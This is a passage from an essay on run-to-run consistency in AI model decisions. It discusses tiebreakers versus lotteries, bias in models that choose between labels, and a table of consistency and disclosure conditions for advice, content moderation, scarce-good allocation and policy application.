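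Courts also avoid chance by using tiebreakers. If the evidence in an ordinary civil case is exactly balanced, the plaintiff loses. A platform could decide that a post stays up whenever repeated runs are closely divided. The result would be more predictable, and the platform wouldn't have to pretend that the case was clear. Samaha warns that a tiebreaker can be worse than a lottery, and this one would always favor people who post over people the posts may harm.

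### Accepting or rejecting a system

How much variation is acceptable depends on who makes the decision and whether someone has to go without. A person who asks for advice can weigh the argument and ignore it, but a moderation ruling takes effect even if its reasons are bad. When there isn't enough of something for everyone, chance can legitimately play a part, but only after people's claims have been assessed. The draw should then use a proper random number generator rather than a model's own choice between "A" and "B", because some models strongly favor one label or position.

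The table lists the conditions a system must meet for each use. A tester should decide before the test how much deviation to tolerate, and should reject a system that fails any condition for its intended use. Where a condition requires something to stay the same, it must stay the same across rewordings as well as repeated runs.

| Use | What must stay the same | What may vary | What the system must disclose |
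|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The verdict on clear cases. On close calls, the statement that the case is close and the main considerations on each side | The phrasing, which compatible reason comes first, and which of two permissible options the model recommends | That the case is close, the best reason for the other side, and that another run might recommend the other option |
| Content moderation | The ruling on equivalent posts, whoever wrote them and however well, and the rule behind it | The phrasing of the explanation, and which rulings people check at random | The rule, the reason it applies, any tiebreaker, and how to appeal |
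| Allocation of a scarce good | The assessment of each person's claim, and the odds for people with equal claims | Who wins the draw | The criteria, the odds, the fact that a draw decided the result, and how outsiders can check it |
| Application of a written policy | The ruling on the same facts, and the reading of vague clauses | The phrasing, and choices that the policy expressly leaves open | The clause and facts behind the ruling, any choice the policy left open, and who can correct a mistake |
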